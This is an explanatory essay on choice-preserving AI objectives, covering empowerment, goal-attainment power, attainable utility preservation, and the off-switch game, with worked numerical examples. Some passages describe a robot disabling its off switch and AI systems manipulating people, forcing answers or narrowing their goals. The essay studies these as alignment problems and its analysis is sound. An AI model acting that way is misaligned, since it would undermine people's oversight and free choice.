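# AI objectives that keep people's future choices open, and how they fail

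## What does it mean to ask an AI to keep people's choices open?

A choice-preserving objective rewards an AI system based on what people can still choose and bring about, whatever they want. The idea comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want. Much of the field tries to get an AI to work out what people want and then deliver it. A smaller group of researchers would have the AI let people decide what they want and protect their ability to do so.

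Suppose a woman has a job offer in another city and an AI assistant that handles her email. The assistant could decide for her by accepting the offer because it predicts she will like the job. It could persuade her to accept by writing a summary that dwells on the salary, because it knows she worries about money. Or it could find out that the employer would wait two more weeks and that her landlord would end the lease early for a month's rent, and tell her both. The third course gives her more options than she had before, and the assistant doesn't need a view on whether she should move. A choice-preserving objective is an attempt to specify, precisely enough for a machine, what makes that course better.

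Researchers take most of their vocabulary for this from reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns from rewards. A *state* describes a situation at some moment, such as a woman having an open offer, a lease that runs to June and three months' savings. An *action* is anything she or the assistant can do to change the state. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or the probabilities of several actions, for every state. A *goal* is a set of states she might want to reach, such as all those where she lives near her parents next year. The AI's *world model* represents how the world, including people, responds to actions. Its *objective* is the score it tries to raise. An ordinary assistant's objective scores a state by how well it fits her goal, or the AI's best guess at her goal, while a choice-preserving objective scores the state by how much she could still reach from it.

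### Why not learn what people want?

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, argue against having an AI infer what people want, because people's preferences change, cannot be identified from behaviour, and cannot be predicted with certainty. Their proposed AI therefore forms no beliefs about which goals a person actually has, an approach usually called goal-agnostic.

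The point about behaviour is the least obvious of these. Suppose the woman has already turned down two jobs in other cities. She may love her own city, or dread change, or the jobs may have been poor. Her refusals fit all three explanations, and the assistant can choose one only by assuming something about how well her behaviour serves her aims. If she dreads change but the assistant assumes that she always acts in her own interest, it will mistake her dread for love of her city.

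A wrong guess about what someone wants can also be self-reinforcing. If an assistant wrongly concludes that a user wants to stay where she is, it will stop showing her jobs elsewhere. She then applies for none, and her record increasingly suggests that she wants to stay. In a system that millions of people rely on, the same loop could entrench a mistaken picture of what people value for a very long time, a danger called value lock-in.

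Heitzig and Potham want the AI to rely mostly on structure, that is, on which states lead to which others and with what probability. They argue that a list of the freedoms that matter would be hard for a designer to compile, and that an AI would need a deep grasp of meaning to apply it.

Even so, a goal-agnostic AI has to know a good deal about people. According to *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), it needs to understand how the world moves from state to state and have a model of how humans behave *given* a goal. The assistant need not know whether the woman wants to move, but it must predict what she would do if she did, including whether she would put off the paperwork until the offer lapsed. Part of the original difficulty then returns, because Heitzig and Potham suggest that the AI might estimate how rational people are by observing them, and it is hard to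 judge how well someone pursues a goal without knowing the goal.

### How an obedient AI could narrow later choices

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that serving only what people say they want is not safe either, though it looks more modest than learning their values. They criticise the common definition of alignment, on which an AI is safe if it does what people intend or would approve of. That definition treats human intentions as outside the AI's influence, but in practice the AI's recommendations help to form the intentions it then serves. An AI that tries to maximise approval can get better at hard requests or lead people to make easier ones. Mitelut and colleagues expect a drift towards easier requests, because people with few and predictable goals take less computation to please.

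People might not notice their goals drifting under an AI's influence. Mitelut and colleagues draw on research into the sense of agency, the feeling that one's actions are one's own. According to the account they consider best supported, the brain predicts what an action will do, compares the prediction with what happens, and produces a feeling of control when they match. Because this comparison doesn't track where the wish to act came from, a person whose goals an AI has reshaped could still feel fully in charge.

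To address this, they score agency separately from approval. They define agency as the future availability of options and freedoms that lead to well-being. Each goal *g* open to a person gets a value *f(g)*, which reflects both how good the goal is for that person and how able the person is to reach it. The AI then picks the action with the highest sum of expected approval and total agency afterwards. In a plain total, a large gain on one goal can offset the complete loss of another, so they multiply the new value of any goal whose value has fallen by a penalty factor, ζ.

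Unfortunately, this doesn't fix the problem when a goal is lost completely. If an unreachable goal has a value of 0, the penalty factor multiplies 0 and has no effect. Say two goals are worth 5 each, and an action would take them to 12 and 0. The plain total rises from 10 to 12, and with the penalty it is still 12, whatever ζ is. A strongly negative ζ makes things worse, because it can reward an AI for destroying a goal rather than leaving it damaged. At ζ = −10, leaving the second goal at 1 gives a total of 2, while destroying it gives 12. Mitelut and colleagues offer their formula only as a conceptual sketch, and a penalty on the size of the fall in a goal's value would avoid this problem.

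In the simplest of their simulations, an AI only watches a simulated person choose at random among four gambles with the same average payoff, and estimates what each is worth. Over ten runs of 10,000 choices, the AI rated a 10% chance of 10 points as the best gamble 31% of the time, and a 1% chance of 100 points only 18% of the time. So the AI can become biased even when its picture of the rewards is accurate.

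In the next simulations, the person's valuation of four equally good options drifted at random. Without an AI, the person kept using all four at broadly similar rates. Mitelut and colleagues then added an AI that recommended whatever it expected the person to value most, and let it nudge the options' values with 1/200 of the force of the random drift. Over 10,000 steps, the person's choices narrowed to a single option. When the AI knew only the person's starting values and never updated them, the effect was weaker but still occurred. A hard limit on how far the AI could move any option's value did preserve the choices, though Mitelut and colleagues call this result trivial.

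The figure of 1/200 is less alarming than it sounds, because random drift mostly cancels itself out. 10,000 random steps of size 1 typically carry a value about 100 units from its start, while 10,000 nudges of 0.005 in one direction add up to 50. The researchers also deliberately built in the harmful loop, in which the AI's favourite option gains value because it is the favourite. They showed that this loop is enough to cause the harm, even if the AI doesn't deceive the person or misjudge their initial values. A simulation with four options can't show whether real people's wishes respond to an AI's recommendations in this way.

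A reader of the forum post summarising the work, also titled *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, objected that wanting several good options is itself a human value. An AI that learned human values properly would learn that one too, so the reader asked why agency should be treated as a separate problem. The reply was that agency needs priority outside the ordinary trade-offs, because human values are flexible and biology sets no hard limit on how far they can shrink. I think the disagreement is about whether human values stay fixed while the AI learns them.

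A separate term for keeping options open is redundant if the AI learns people's preferences without changing them. But if its influence does change them, it could one day learn, correctly, that people no longer mind having only one option.

### "Un-asking" the question of value

A more radical response is to stop asking what people value, which one alignment researcher calls "un-asking" human values. Any interpretation of a request leaves room for paternalism, meaning overriding or steering a person's choice for their own benefit. So the AI should interpret as little as it can and try to widen the range of outcomes the person could reach.

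The same researcher admits that this is close to a paradox, because an AI that protects "meaningful" choice already relies on a view of what is meaningful. If someone's apple is cut into eighths, they have more things to pick up but can no longer choose a whole apple over a sliced one. Whether cutting the apple widened or narrowed their choice depends on which differences count, and somebody has to decide that. The same problem arises when comparing choices over time, since a person who is free to take on crippling debt today may have very little freedom in ten years.

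Proposals vary in how goal-agnostic they are and in how openly they judge which goals count. Mitelut and colleagues count only goals that promote well-being, so their AI needs a theory of well-being. Heitzig and Potham allow a goal to be any condition a human might desire, but the designer still makes a judgement when choosing the set of possible goals and the states the world model can tell apart.

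### From a drive for machines to a rule for protecting people

The idea began as a way to motivate artificial agents, not to protect people. In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv sought a single drive to replace the utility functions that engineers design separately for each task. They noticed that different things animals and people pursue all let them do more. Sugar gives a bacterium more time to move and reproduce, status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money gives a person more opportunities. Players of the board game Othello had similarly learned to value mobility, the number of moves open to them. Klyubin and colleagues called this common factor empowerment and measured it in bits, as the channel capacity from an agent's actions to what it later senses. A later paper, *Keep Your Options Open*, applied the measure to a physical robot, Sony's AIBO.

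An AI that maximises its own empowerment gathers control for itself, which is one of alignment researchers' main fears. In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani (2017) had the robot raise the human's empowerment as well as its own. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws tell a robot to prevent harm to humans, obey them, and preserve itself, in that order of priority. Salge and Polani saw little hope of programming such rules in words, because lawyers still argue over what "harm" means and a robot perceives the world quite differently from a human. Quanta Magazine's *How to Build a Robot That Wants to Change the World* (2017) described their approach as bottom-up, in contrast with top-down philosophical definitions of good behaviour.

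They replaced the law about protecting humans with a measure of the human's empowerment, the law about self-preservation with the robot's own empowerment, and the law about obedience with the influence that the human's actions have on what the robot senses. This last measure rewards the robot for staying within reach and reacting predictably. In one simulation, a laser beam blocks a person's way but cannot hurt the robot. The robot scores highest when it stands in the beam and lets the person pass, but only if the person is close enough to the beam to use the gap. The score drops if the robot crowds the person, because its body then gets in the way.

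Salge and Polani did not offer this as a complete ethics. The robot has to recognise humans and model what they can perceive and do. It also looks only a fixed number of steps ahead, and they concede that the method suits short-term interactions best. Their example is environmental laws, which restrict what people may do now to limit damage much later. A robot with a short horizon would account only for the restriction.

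Others then looked for versions of empowerment that are easier to compute. In one line of work traced by Heitzig and Potham, Du and colleagues (2020) replaced empowerment with a proxy based on how widely outcomes vary under random behaviour, and Myers and colleagues (2024) learned an approximation from data. In 2022, Jacob Cannell argued that an AI that empowered people over the long run would serve most of what they value. Heitzig and Potham's proposal replaces channel capacity with a measure of how reliably a person could reach each of many possible goals, and combines the results across a population. *A Fair Objective* continues in this direction, on the grounds that the older measure ignores people's limited rationality and offers no way to add up the power of several people.

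Two hopes make these objectives attractive. One is that the AI would have a reason not to manipulate anyone. Manipulation here means influence that makes a person's choice serve the influencer's aim and bypasses the person's own judgement. An assistant that scores points when the woman takes the job has a reason to manipulate her. If its score depends on what she *could* do, whichever way she decides, that reason seems to disappear, and clouding her judgement might even lower its score. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* questions whether this can be made precise. It offers the guess that neither manipulation nor empowerment has an exact definition to find, because people's ideas of both rest on confused intuitions about free will.

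The other hope is that by protecting people's options, an AI would also protect their safety and health, without anyone having to list these as goals. A dead person can't choose anything, and a gravely ill person can't choose much. Salge and Polani describe a computer-game companion, built on the same principle, that kills enemies about to shoot the player. Its designers gave it no rule about death, but it protects the player because a dead player has an empowerment of zero.

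## How can a person's range of future choices be measured?

A choice-preserving objective needs a number for how much a person can still choose. The simplest candidate is the number of options they have. If the woman with the job offer can stay or move, she has two options, and if she can also retrain, she has three.

Economists have given counting a formal defence. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, Pattanaik and Xu (1990) looked for a way to rank sets of options by the freedom they offer, and started from three axioms:

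- Any two sets with a single option each offer equal freedom, because neither leaves a choice.
- Two options offer more freedom than one of them alone.
- Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

The only ranking that satisfies all three axioms orders sets by their number of options. Any two pairs must tie. For example, {stay, move} ties with {retrain, retire} because both tie with {retrain, move}. "Stay" alone ties with "retrain" alone, so adding "move" to both gives a tie between {stay, move} and {retrain, move}. "Move" alone ties with "retire" alone, so adding "retrain" to both gives a tie between {retrain, move} and {retrain, retire}. Similar steps show that larger sets of equal size also tie, and the second axiom puts larger sets above smaller ones.

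Pattanaik and Xu themselves called this principle naive. The third axiom works badly when options are nearly alike. "Stay" alone ties with "move on 1 March" alone, so adding "move on 2 March" to each makes a choice between staying and moving equal to a choice between two moving dates. An AI that maximised this count could offer the woman a hundred moving dates and never check whether she could keep her flat.

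Later work tried to account for how much the options differ. *Freedom of choice* (Klemisch-Ahlert, 1993) compared counting options with a criterion based on the range they span, and looked for ways to settle conflicts between the two. In 2000, Pattanaik and Xu proposed a rule that starts from a given judgement of which options are similar, and *On Diversity and Freedom of Choice* (Lahiri, 2001) showed that it is the only rule that satisfies adapted versions of the three axioms. But *Freedom of choice and diversity of options* (van Hees, 2004) examined several ways to measure the distance between options without using anyone's preferences, and each led to an impossibility result. So someone has to judge which options are similar, and even then requirements that look reasonable can conflict.

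Counting also ignores probability. An application with a 5% chance of success counts for as much as a signed contract.

### Entropy rewards noise

Entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory, does take probability into account. If outcome *s* has probability *p(s)*, the entropy is

*H(S)* = −Σ *p(s)* log₂ *p(s)*

in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and *N* equally likely outcomes have log₂ *N* bits. Unlikely outcomes add little. If one future has a probability of 97% and three others have 1% each, the entropy is only about 0.24 bits, although a simple count gives four.

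An AI could try to keep the entropy of a person's future high, on the theory that an open future is hard to predict, but the easiest way to raise entropy is to add noise. Suppose the AI picks one of four cities at random, with equal odds, and signs a contract there on the person's behalf. The person's future now has 2 bits of entropy, more than if they could choose between staying and moving, but they have no say in it. Du and colleagues' proxy for empowerment, which measures how widely outcomes vary under random behaviour, has the same weakness wherever chance also affects the outcome.

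Psychologists have found that people dislike this kind of openness. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) cites Martin Seligman's work on learned helplessness, which holds that people learn to avoid situations where their actions have random effects or none, and that being forced into them can damage mental health. It also describes a more recent study in which people associated low empowerment in a control task with frustration, and performed better when their empowerment was high.

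### Mutual information and channel capacity

To separate control from noise, a measure has to look at how much of the variation in outcomes comes from the person's actions. Mutual information does this by subtracting the part that the actions leave unexplained:

*I(A;S)* = *H(S)* − *H(S|A)*

Here *A* is the person's action, *S* is the later state, and *H(S|A)* is the average uncertainty about the state once you know the action. In the lottery over four cities, the uncertainty about where the woman will live is 2 bits whether or not you know what she did, so the mutual information is 0.

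Now take a switch that turns a lamp on or off, and suppose a person uses both positions equally often. The lamp's state has 1 bit of entropy. If the switch always works, knowing its position removes all of the uncertainty, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If it misfires 11% of the time, the remaining uncertainty is

−0.11 log₂ 0.11 − 0.89 log₂ 0.89 ≈ 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.50

which leaves about 0.5 bits. An error rate of 11% costs half the control because nobody knows in advance which presses will fail. At an error rate of 50% nothing is left.

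Mutual information depends on what people actually do, which makes it a poor measure of what they *could* do. If someone always leaves the lamp on, its state never varies and the mutual information is 0, though she could turn it off whenever she liked. Channel capacity removes this dependence by taking the largest mutual information that any pattern of actions could produce:

*E* = max over *p(a)* of *I(A;S)*

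Klyubin and colleagues named this quantity empowerment. It is 0 when actions make no difference, and log₂ *N* when a person can reliably bring about any one of *N* distinguishable states. The pattern of actions that achieves the maximum is usually very random, and it is used only to score the situation, not to predict what the person will do.

Channel capacity solves the problem of noise, but it counts control over everything equally, including things nobody cares about. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) illustrates this problem with a small example. A person has four possible goals and three time steps. The AI can let the person pursue the goals, or block them and connect a board of seven on-off toggles that have nothing to do with any goal.

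If the board is connected, the person can flip one of seven toggles or do nothing at each of three steps, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 distinguishable histories, or 9 bits. If the goals are open instead, the person can reach one of four goals at one of three times or reach none, which gives 13 histories, or about 3.70 bits. An AI that maximised empowerment would therefore connect the board, and the person could attain none of their goals. Adding toggles or time steps can make the difference arbitrarily large.

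A second problem is that channel capacity doesn't depend on whether the controls do what people expect. A switch that always does the opposite of its label has a capacity of 1 bit, just like a normal one. This is reasonable if the person knows about the reversal, but someone who trusts the label will get the wrong result every time. Reddy, Levine and Dragan noticed a related problem in 2022 with interfaces that learn from their users. Randomly swapping the keys doesn't change how much information flows from the user's commands to the next state.

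### Goal-attainment power

Heitzig and Potham address both problems by reintroducing goals. For each goal on a list of possible goals, their AI estimates how likely a person would be to reach it if they tried. It still doesn't infer which goal the person has.

They call the answer the person's capability, *C*. For a state *s* and a goal *g*, it follows a simple recursion:

- *C(s,g)* = 1 if the goal is already met in *s*.
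- *C(s,g)* = 0 if everything ends in *s* and the goal isn't met.
- Otherwise, *C(s,g)* = γ × the expected value of *C(s′,g)*, where *s′* is the next state.

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes a distant goal count for less than a near one. The expected value depends on the world, the AI's policy, and what the AI predicts this person and others would do.

Suppose the woman's goal is to live near her parents. Her landlord must first release her from the lease, which has a probability of 80%. She must then return the contract in time, which the AI puts at 50% because she tends to put off paperwork. Failure at either step puts the goal out of reach. If γ is 0.9, then working backwards, her capability once she is released from the lease is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and her capability today is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.45 ≈ 0.32. If a reminder from the AI would raise the 50% to 90%, her capability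 today would rise to about 0.58. The reminder would not change channel capacity, because she could have returned the contract without it.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* derives part of this recursion from six axioms. Capability depends only on how probable each course of events is. It is 0 exactly when the person has no chance of reaching the goal, and 1 exactly when the goal is already met. Before that point, it depends only on the capabilities the person might have at the next step, and it rises continuously as those rise. It also satisfies an independence condition, under which a possibility that two states share cannot affect which of them ranks higher. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem on choice under uncertainty then implies that the AI must transform the next-step capabilities, average them, and transform the result. The axioms don't determine the transformations.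 The paper uses the simplest ones, which give a plain average multiplied by γ, and acknowledges that this choice is pragmatic.

The AI then combines the capabilities for all goals into a single number, goal-attainment power:

*I(s)* = log₂ Σ *C(s,g)*^ζ

with the sum running over all possible goals *g* (this *I* is not the *I* of mutual information). Each part of the formula comes from a requirement on how the measure should behave.

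The sum comes from four requirements. All goals count equally, whatever their labels. Raising any capability raises power. If two states tie on some goal, that goal does not affect which one ranks higher. Adding a goal the person cannot reach changes nothing.

The exponent ζ (zeta) comes from two more requirements. The first is that shifting capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power, which reflects a preference for reliability. At ζ = 2, for example, capabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 have squares that sum to 0.50, while the squares of 0.4 and 0.6 sum to 0.52. The second is that delaying all goals equally doesn't change how states rank. Together, these requirements mean that each capability must be raised to an exponent ζ greater than 1.

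Measuring choice by the logarithm of the number of options lets independent choices be added together. If someone can choose between two jobs and, separately, among three hobbies, they have six combinations, and log₂ 6 = log₂ 2 + log₂ 3.

### How the measure treats chance

At ζ = 2, a person who can bring about either of two outcomes with certainty has a sum of 1² + 1² = 2, so their power is 1 bit. If a coin toss decides between the two outcomes whatever the person does, the sum is ¼ + ¼ = ½ and their power is −1 bit. These figures leave out discounting and goals already met. The table compares the measures on several simple cases, with each outcome counted as one goal. The entropies are for a person who uses all available actions equally often.

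| Situation | Entropy | Channel capacity | Goal-attainment power (ζ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed outcome, whatever the person does | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One of four outcomes, by lot | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Choice between two coin tosses, four different outcomes in all | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Switch that always works | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Switch that misfires 11% of the time | 1 | 0.5 | 0.66 |
| Reversed switch that the person believes is normal | 1 | 1 | No finite score, as every capability is 0 |

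In the full measure in *A Fair Objective*, power never falls below 0 because the present state always meets at least one goal. If exactly one goal is already met, the order from most to least power is still two sure outcomes (log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits), one fixed outcome (1 bit), and a coin toss (log₂ 1.5 ≈ 0.58 bits).

The argument for setting ζ to exactly 2 is based on symmetry. With *k* outcomes, a person in full control has log₂ *k* bits, and a person whose outcome is fixed has 0. If chance picks evenly among the outcomes, the score is (1 − ζ) log₂ *k*. *A Fair Objective* interprets this last case as nature having all the power, and suggests that its score should be as far below 0 as the score for full control is above it, which requires ζ = 2.

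The choice of ζ can change which of two lives counts as freer. Suppose one person has a single guaranteed career, and another could try for any of ten careers, each with a 30% chance of success. Ignoring what happens after a failure, the ten chances give log₂(10 × 0.09) ≈ −0.15 bits at ζ = 2, slightly less than the guaranteed career's 0 bits. At ζ = 1.5, they give about 0.72 bits. Both values of ζ satisfy the axioms.

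The penalty for noise also depends on the pragmatic choice in the recursion. The six axioms would also allow an AI to average the cubes of the next-step capabilities and take the cube root. A 50% chance would then count as 0.79, and a coin toss that the person can't influence would score ⅓ of a bit at ζ = 2, more than a fixed outcome. So the axioms alone don't prevent noise from counting as power. Ruling that out requires treating capability as a plain probability, which is the natural reading but an additional assumption.

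### How goal-attainment power relates to empowerment

Proposition 3 of *A Fair Objective* shows that, for a single choice by one person, goal-attainment power is at least as large as channel capacity if every outcome is a goal, ζ is 1, and the person always picks the action most likely to achieve the goal. At ζ = 1, the switch that misfires 11% of the time has a power of log₂ 1.78 ≈ 0.83 bits and a capacity of 0.5 bits.

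For larger ζ, goal-attainment power is at least as large as a modified capacity, the maximum of

*I(A;S)* − (ζ − 1) *H(S|A)*

The subtracted term penalises uncertainty that remains after the person has acted. In the choice between two coin tosses, the person controls 1 bit and chance decides another, so at ζ = 2 the modified capacity is 0, the same as the goal-attainment power in the table. The paper only conjectures that similar inequalities hold when people make several choices in a row.

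The inequality can fail once people make mistakes. Suppose the switch works perfectly but the person pushes it the wrong way 30% of the time. Its capacity is still 1 bit, because capacity depends only on what the switch can do, but goal-attainment power at ζ = 1 falls to log₂ 1.4 ≈ 0.49 bits. An AI that maximises goal-attainment power therefore has a reason to make controls easier to use, and sometimes to offer fewer options.

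The toggle board shows that high empowerment does not guarantee any goal-attainment power, but Ruiz-Serra and colleagues found a bound in the other direction. They used goal revelation, the mutual information between a person's goal and the outcome, which measures how much an observer could learn about the goal by watching what happens. If people usually get what they aim for, an observer can usually infer their aim from the result, so high goal-attainment power guarantees a certain amount of revelation. Since a goal can affect the world only through the person's actions, revelation cannot exceed channel capacity, so high goal-attainment power also guarantees some empowerment.

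According to the paper, the AI model Claude did the derivations and drafted the text while one author steered the work, and other AI instances checked it. The general theorem would benefit from an independent check, but the toggle board is small enough to verify by hand.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 50,000 randomly generated one-step situations with eight actions and five outcomes. Channel capacity averaged 0.585 bits, between the guaranteed minimum of 0.274 and the average goal-attainment power of 1.228 (at ζ = 1). The guaranteed minimum rises and falls with goal-attainment power. Its rank correlation with capacity was 0.58, so the two measures put a pair of situations in the same order about 79% of the time. These conditions favoured agreement, because every outcome counted as a goal and no controls were swapped. Agreement can disappear entirely when there are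 irrelevant toggles or reversed switches.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli proposed a related idea in 2020, called attainable utility preservation, which is meant to stop an AI from causing side effects while it works on a task. The AI receives its normal reward for the task minus a penalty. The penalty is based on how much an action would change the AI's ability to pursue each of a set of additional goals, compared with doing nothing. If the action would raise this ability from 0.5 to 0.7 for one goal and lower it from 0.8 to 0.5 for another, the penalty is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, multiplied by a weight that the designer sets.

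Turner and colleagues measure how well the AI itself could pursue many possible goals, because damage to the world often affects what the AI could do later, even if nobody listed that kind of damage in advance. Heitzig and Potham borrow the idea of using many possible goals and combine it with work on reachability, meaning whether the AI can still get to various states. But they measure people's capability instead of the AI's. If an assistant cancels the woman's lease, it can still send emails and search for flats as well as before, so Turner and colleagues' penalty may be tiny even though she has lost her home.

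The two approaches also treat gains differently. Attainable utility preservation penalises gains as well as losses, so it discourages the AI from gathering power for itself but gives it no reason to open up new options for anyone. Goal-attainment power rewards the AI for opening up options but doesn't directly limit the AI's own power, and *A Fair Objective* concedes that an AI might gain more power than the people it helps.

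### What the designer still has to choose

Klyubin and colleagues' measure needs a fixed time horizon, given as a number of steps. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) defines it in general as the capacity from a sequence of *n* actions to what the agent senses at the end. On the toggle board, this gives 3 bits for one step and 7 bits for ten, because seven toggles have only 128 possible settings. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues count complete histories instead of end states. Their version gives the board 3 bits for one step and 30 for ten, while access to the four goals gives only 2.3 and 5.4. In goal-attainment power, the discount factor plays a similar role. With ζ = 2, a goal that a person will certainly reach after ten steps adds 0.82 to the sum at γ = 0.99, but only 0.12 at γ = 0.9. The result therefore depends heavily on whether a step lasts a day or a year.

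*The level of detail.* *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) defines empowerment only relative to a horizon and a convention about which states count as different. Goal-attainment power also depends on these if each state is its own goal. Suppose the woman is certain to succeed if she tries to move, and the AI's world model starts to distinguish moving in the rain from moving in sunshine. One goal with a capability of 1 becomes two goals with a capability of ½ each, and at ζ = 2 their contribution to the sum falls from 1 to ½. If the new detail is instead the colour of the van, which she can choose, the contribution rises to 2, although neither change makes her more or less free.

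Goal-attainment power depends on which goals are on the list. When people can attain every listed goal for certain, it equals the logarithm of the number of goals. Pattanaik and Xu's problem then returns, because a list with fifty variants of "drink coffee" and one of "live near my parents" will favour coffee. Heitzig and Potham consider giving more plausible goals more weight, but then somebody must judge plausibility. To avoid choosing a list, an appendix to *A Fair Objective* considers making every possible state a goal. Their earlier version warned that such a list would behave badly when the world model became more detailed. The toggle board problem would also return, because if every complete history counts as a goal, the board offers 512 attainable goals and real assistance offers 13. Goal-attainment power does better than channel capacity in that example only because someone left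 the toggles off the list.

Every capability is a prediction of what a person would do, so it depends on a model of human behaviour. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues stress that their guarantees apply to real people only as far as the model is accurate. Heitzig and Potham's 2025 version is deliberately unrealistic. Its modelled person expects the AI to take the worst action it hasn't ruled out, which gives the AI a reason to make commitments. Suppose that the AI can do task A or task B, and the person has two unlabelled buttons. Before the AI commits to anything, both buttons look equally bad to the modelled person, who presses one at random. Even if the AI plans to respond to each button in a fixed way, the person has only a 50% chance of getting what they want, for a score of −1 bit. If the AI simply does A, the score is 0. If it commits to doing A for one button and B for the other, and the person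 presses the right one, the score is 1 bit.

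## Why would such an AI have a reason not to manipulate people?

An assistant with a choice-preserving objective has no stake in whether a woman takes a job, so it has no motive to manipulate her. But it might still sway her as a side effect of something else, and it has a reason not to only if its objective penalizes swaying her.

Three arguments suggest that it would:

- A free choice is evidence of what a person wants, and steering the choice destroys the evidence.
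- Manipulation narrows what happens, while the AI is supposed to keep the future open.
- What happens to people should depend on what they wanted beforehand, and manipulation breaks that link.

It is easy to run these together, but they apply to different kinds of AI and break down in different places.

### A free choice as evidence

The evidence argument works only for an AI that needs to find something out. It applies most naturally to the assistance game, a model in which an AI helps a person whose preferences it has to learn. Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* bases this approach on three principles: the machine's only aim is to realise human preferences, it starts out unsure what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

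*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a simple case with one robot and one person. The robot has a plan and three options. It can carry out the plan at once, for instance by disabling its off switch. It can announce the plan and wait, so that the person can allow the plan or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which has a value of 0. The person knows the plan's value to her but can't fully explain it, so the robot has only a probability distribution over that value.

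Suppose the assistant is considering accepting the job on the woman's behalf. It thinks the job is worth +10 to her with a probability of 0.6, and −10 with a probability of 0.4. Its expected values are:

- **Accept at once:** 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- **Ask her and leave her free to decide:** 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because she will refuse if the job is wrong for her.
- **Ask her, but manipulate her into agreeing:** 2 again, because she now agrees even if the job is wrong for her.

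Manipulation lowers the assistant's expected value by 4 points, from 6 to 2, because it prevents the person from freely refusing, which would have avoided that loss. If the manipulation works only 90% of the time, the expected value is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 6 = 2.4, so even unreliable manipulation removes most of the benefit of asking.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person chooses rationally, waiting is never worse than acting or stopping, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad. They compared this to a standard result in decision theory, that free information never has a negative expected value. They also considered a person whose response has nothing to do with the plan's value, as if lightning might hit the switch. Waiting is then worth the plan's average value multiplied by the probability that the plan goes ahead, which never beats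 the better of acting and stopping. For a person who will agree no matter what, that probability is 1.

The off-switch game doesn't include manipulation, so extending its argument to manipulation is a reconstruction. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano came close to stating the extended argument in a discussion with Stuart Armstrong. In *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, Armstrong (2016) had criticised assistance games, then known as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. He argued that an AI whose goal depends on what it learns about people will try to control what it learns. It could force a person to confirm whichever preference is easiest to satisfy.

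Christiano replied that influencing what a person says would be pointless for an AI that reasons properly. If the AI recognises its influence, it won't treat the person's words as evidence. If it doesn't recognise the influence, it has no reason to exert it. Jessica Taylor, another participant, pointed out that assistance games treat a person's preferences as a historical fact, which the AI can discover but not alter.

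Christiano's criterion for unbiased learning is that the AI's belief must not change on average. For example, an assistant might start out 60% confident that a job is right for a woman. If it asks her, and she answers freely and knows her own mind, its confidence has a 60% chance of rising to 100% and a 40% chance of falling to 0%, so the average is still 60%. If the assistant has made sure that she will say yes, its confidence must stay at 60% when she does.

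Armstrong answered that this isn't enough, because an AI that forces someone to answer at random can also meet the criterion. If the AI then treats the answer as settling the matter, it gets a definite instruction that doesn't reflect anything the person wants.

He also doubted that an AI would know which answers to discount. If someone at gunpoint reports being very happy, an AI with a sensible model of people would conclude that they are lying, but one that assumes people are always rational would conclude that they enjoy being threatened.

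Taylor and Armstrong argued over a similar case involving heroin. In Taylor's version, the AI assigns a 40% probability that a person likes heroin, which would make a dose worth +5 to them, and a 60% probability that they dislike it, which would make a dose worth −5. It assumes that what they say is 80% reliable whether or not they have had any. Giving them heroin is then worth −1 on average, and the AI would learn nothing from it that it couldn't learn by asking first, so it doesn't give them any.

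Armstrong's AI correctly predicts that a person will ask for more heroin once someone has forced it on them, and it treats every human choice as rational, so it can conclude that people like heroin *if* someone forces it on them. On that theory, the request for more is good evidence of what the person wants, and the AI loses nothing by forcing heroin on them. Christiano and Taylor both thought this was an odd way to build a learner, though Christiano was sceptical that anyone could build the right model of how behaviour relates to preferences. The need for good evidence gives the AI a reason to protect free choices only if it can already tell which choices are free.

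### When the evidence loses its value

People also make mistakes. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extended the analysis to any belief the robot might have and any rate of human error. If the woman makes the right choice with probability *p*, whether the job is good or bad for her, then asking her is worth

0.6 × *p* × 10 − 0.4 × (1 − *p*) × 10 = 10*p* − 4

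This comes to 5 if she is right 90% of the time, and to 2 if she is right 60% of the time. Below 60%, the assistant does better by accepting the job without asking. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as they are here, asking is better than acting only if the person is more likely to be right than the plan is to be good. So the more confident the AI is in its plan, the more reliable a person has to be for the AI to consult them.

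| Probability that the plan is good | Act at once | Ask someone who is always right | Benefit of asking | Reliability needed for asking to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 4 | over 60% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 1 | over 90% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.1 | over 99% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 | never pays |

In the last row, the AI is indifferent about asking someone who never errs and prefers not to ask anyone else. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example where not asking is right, in which a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

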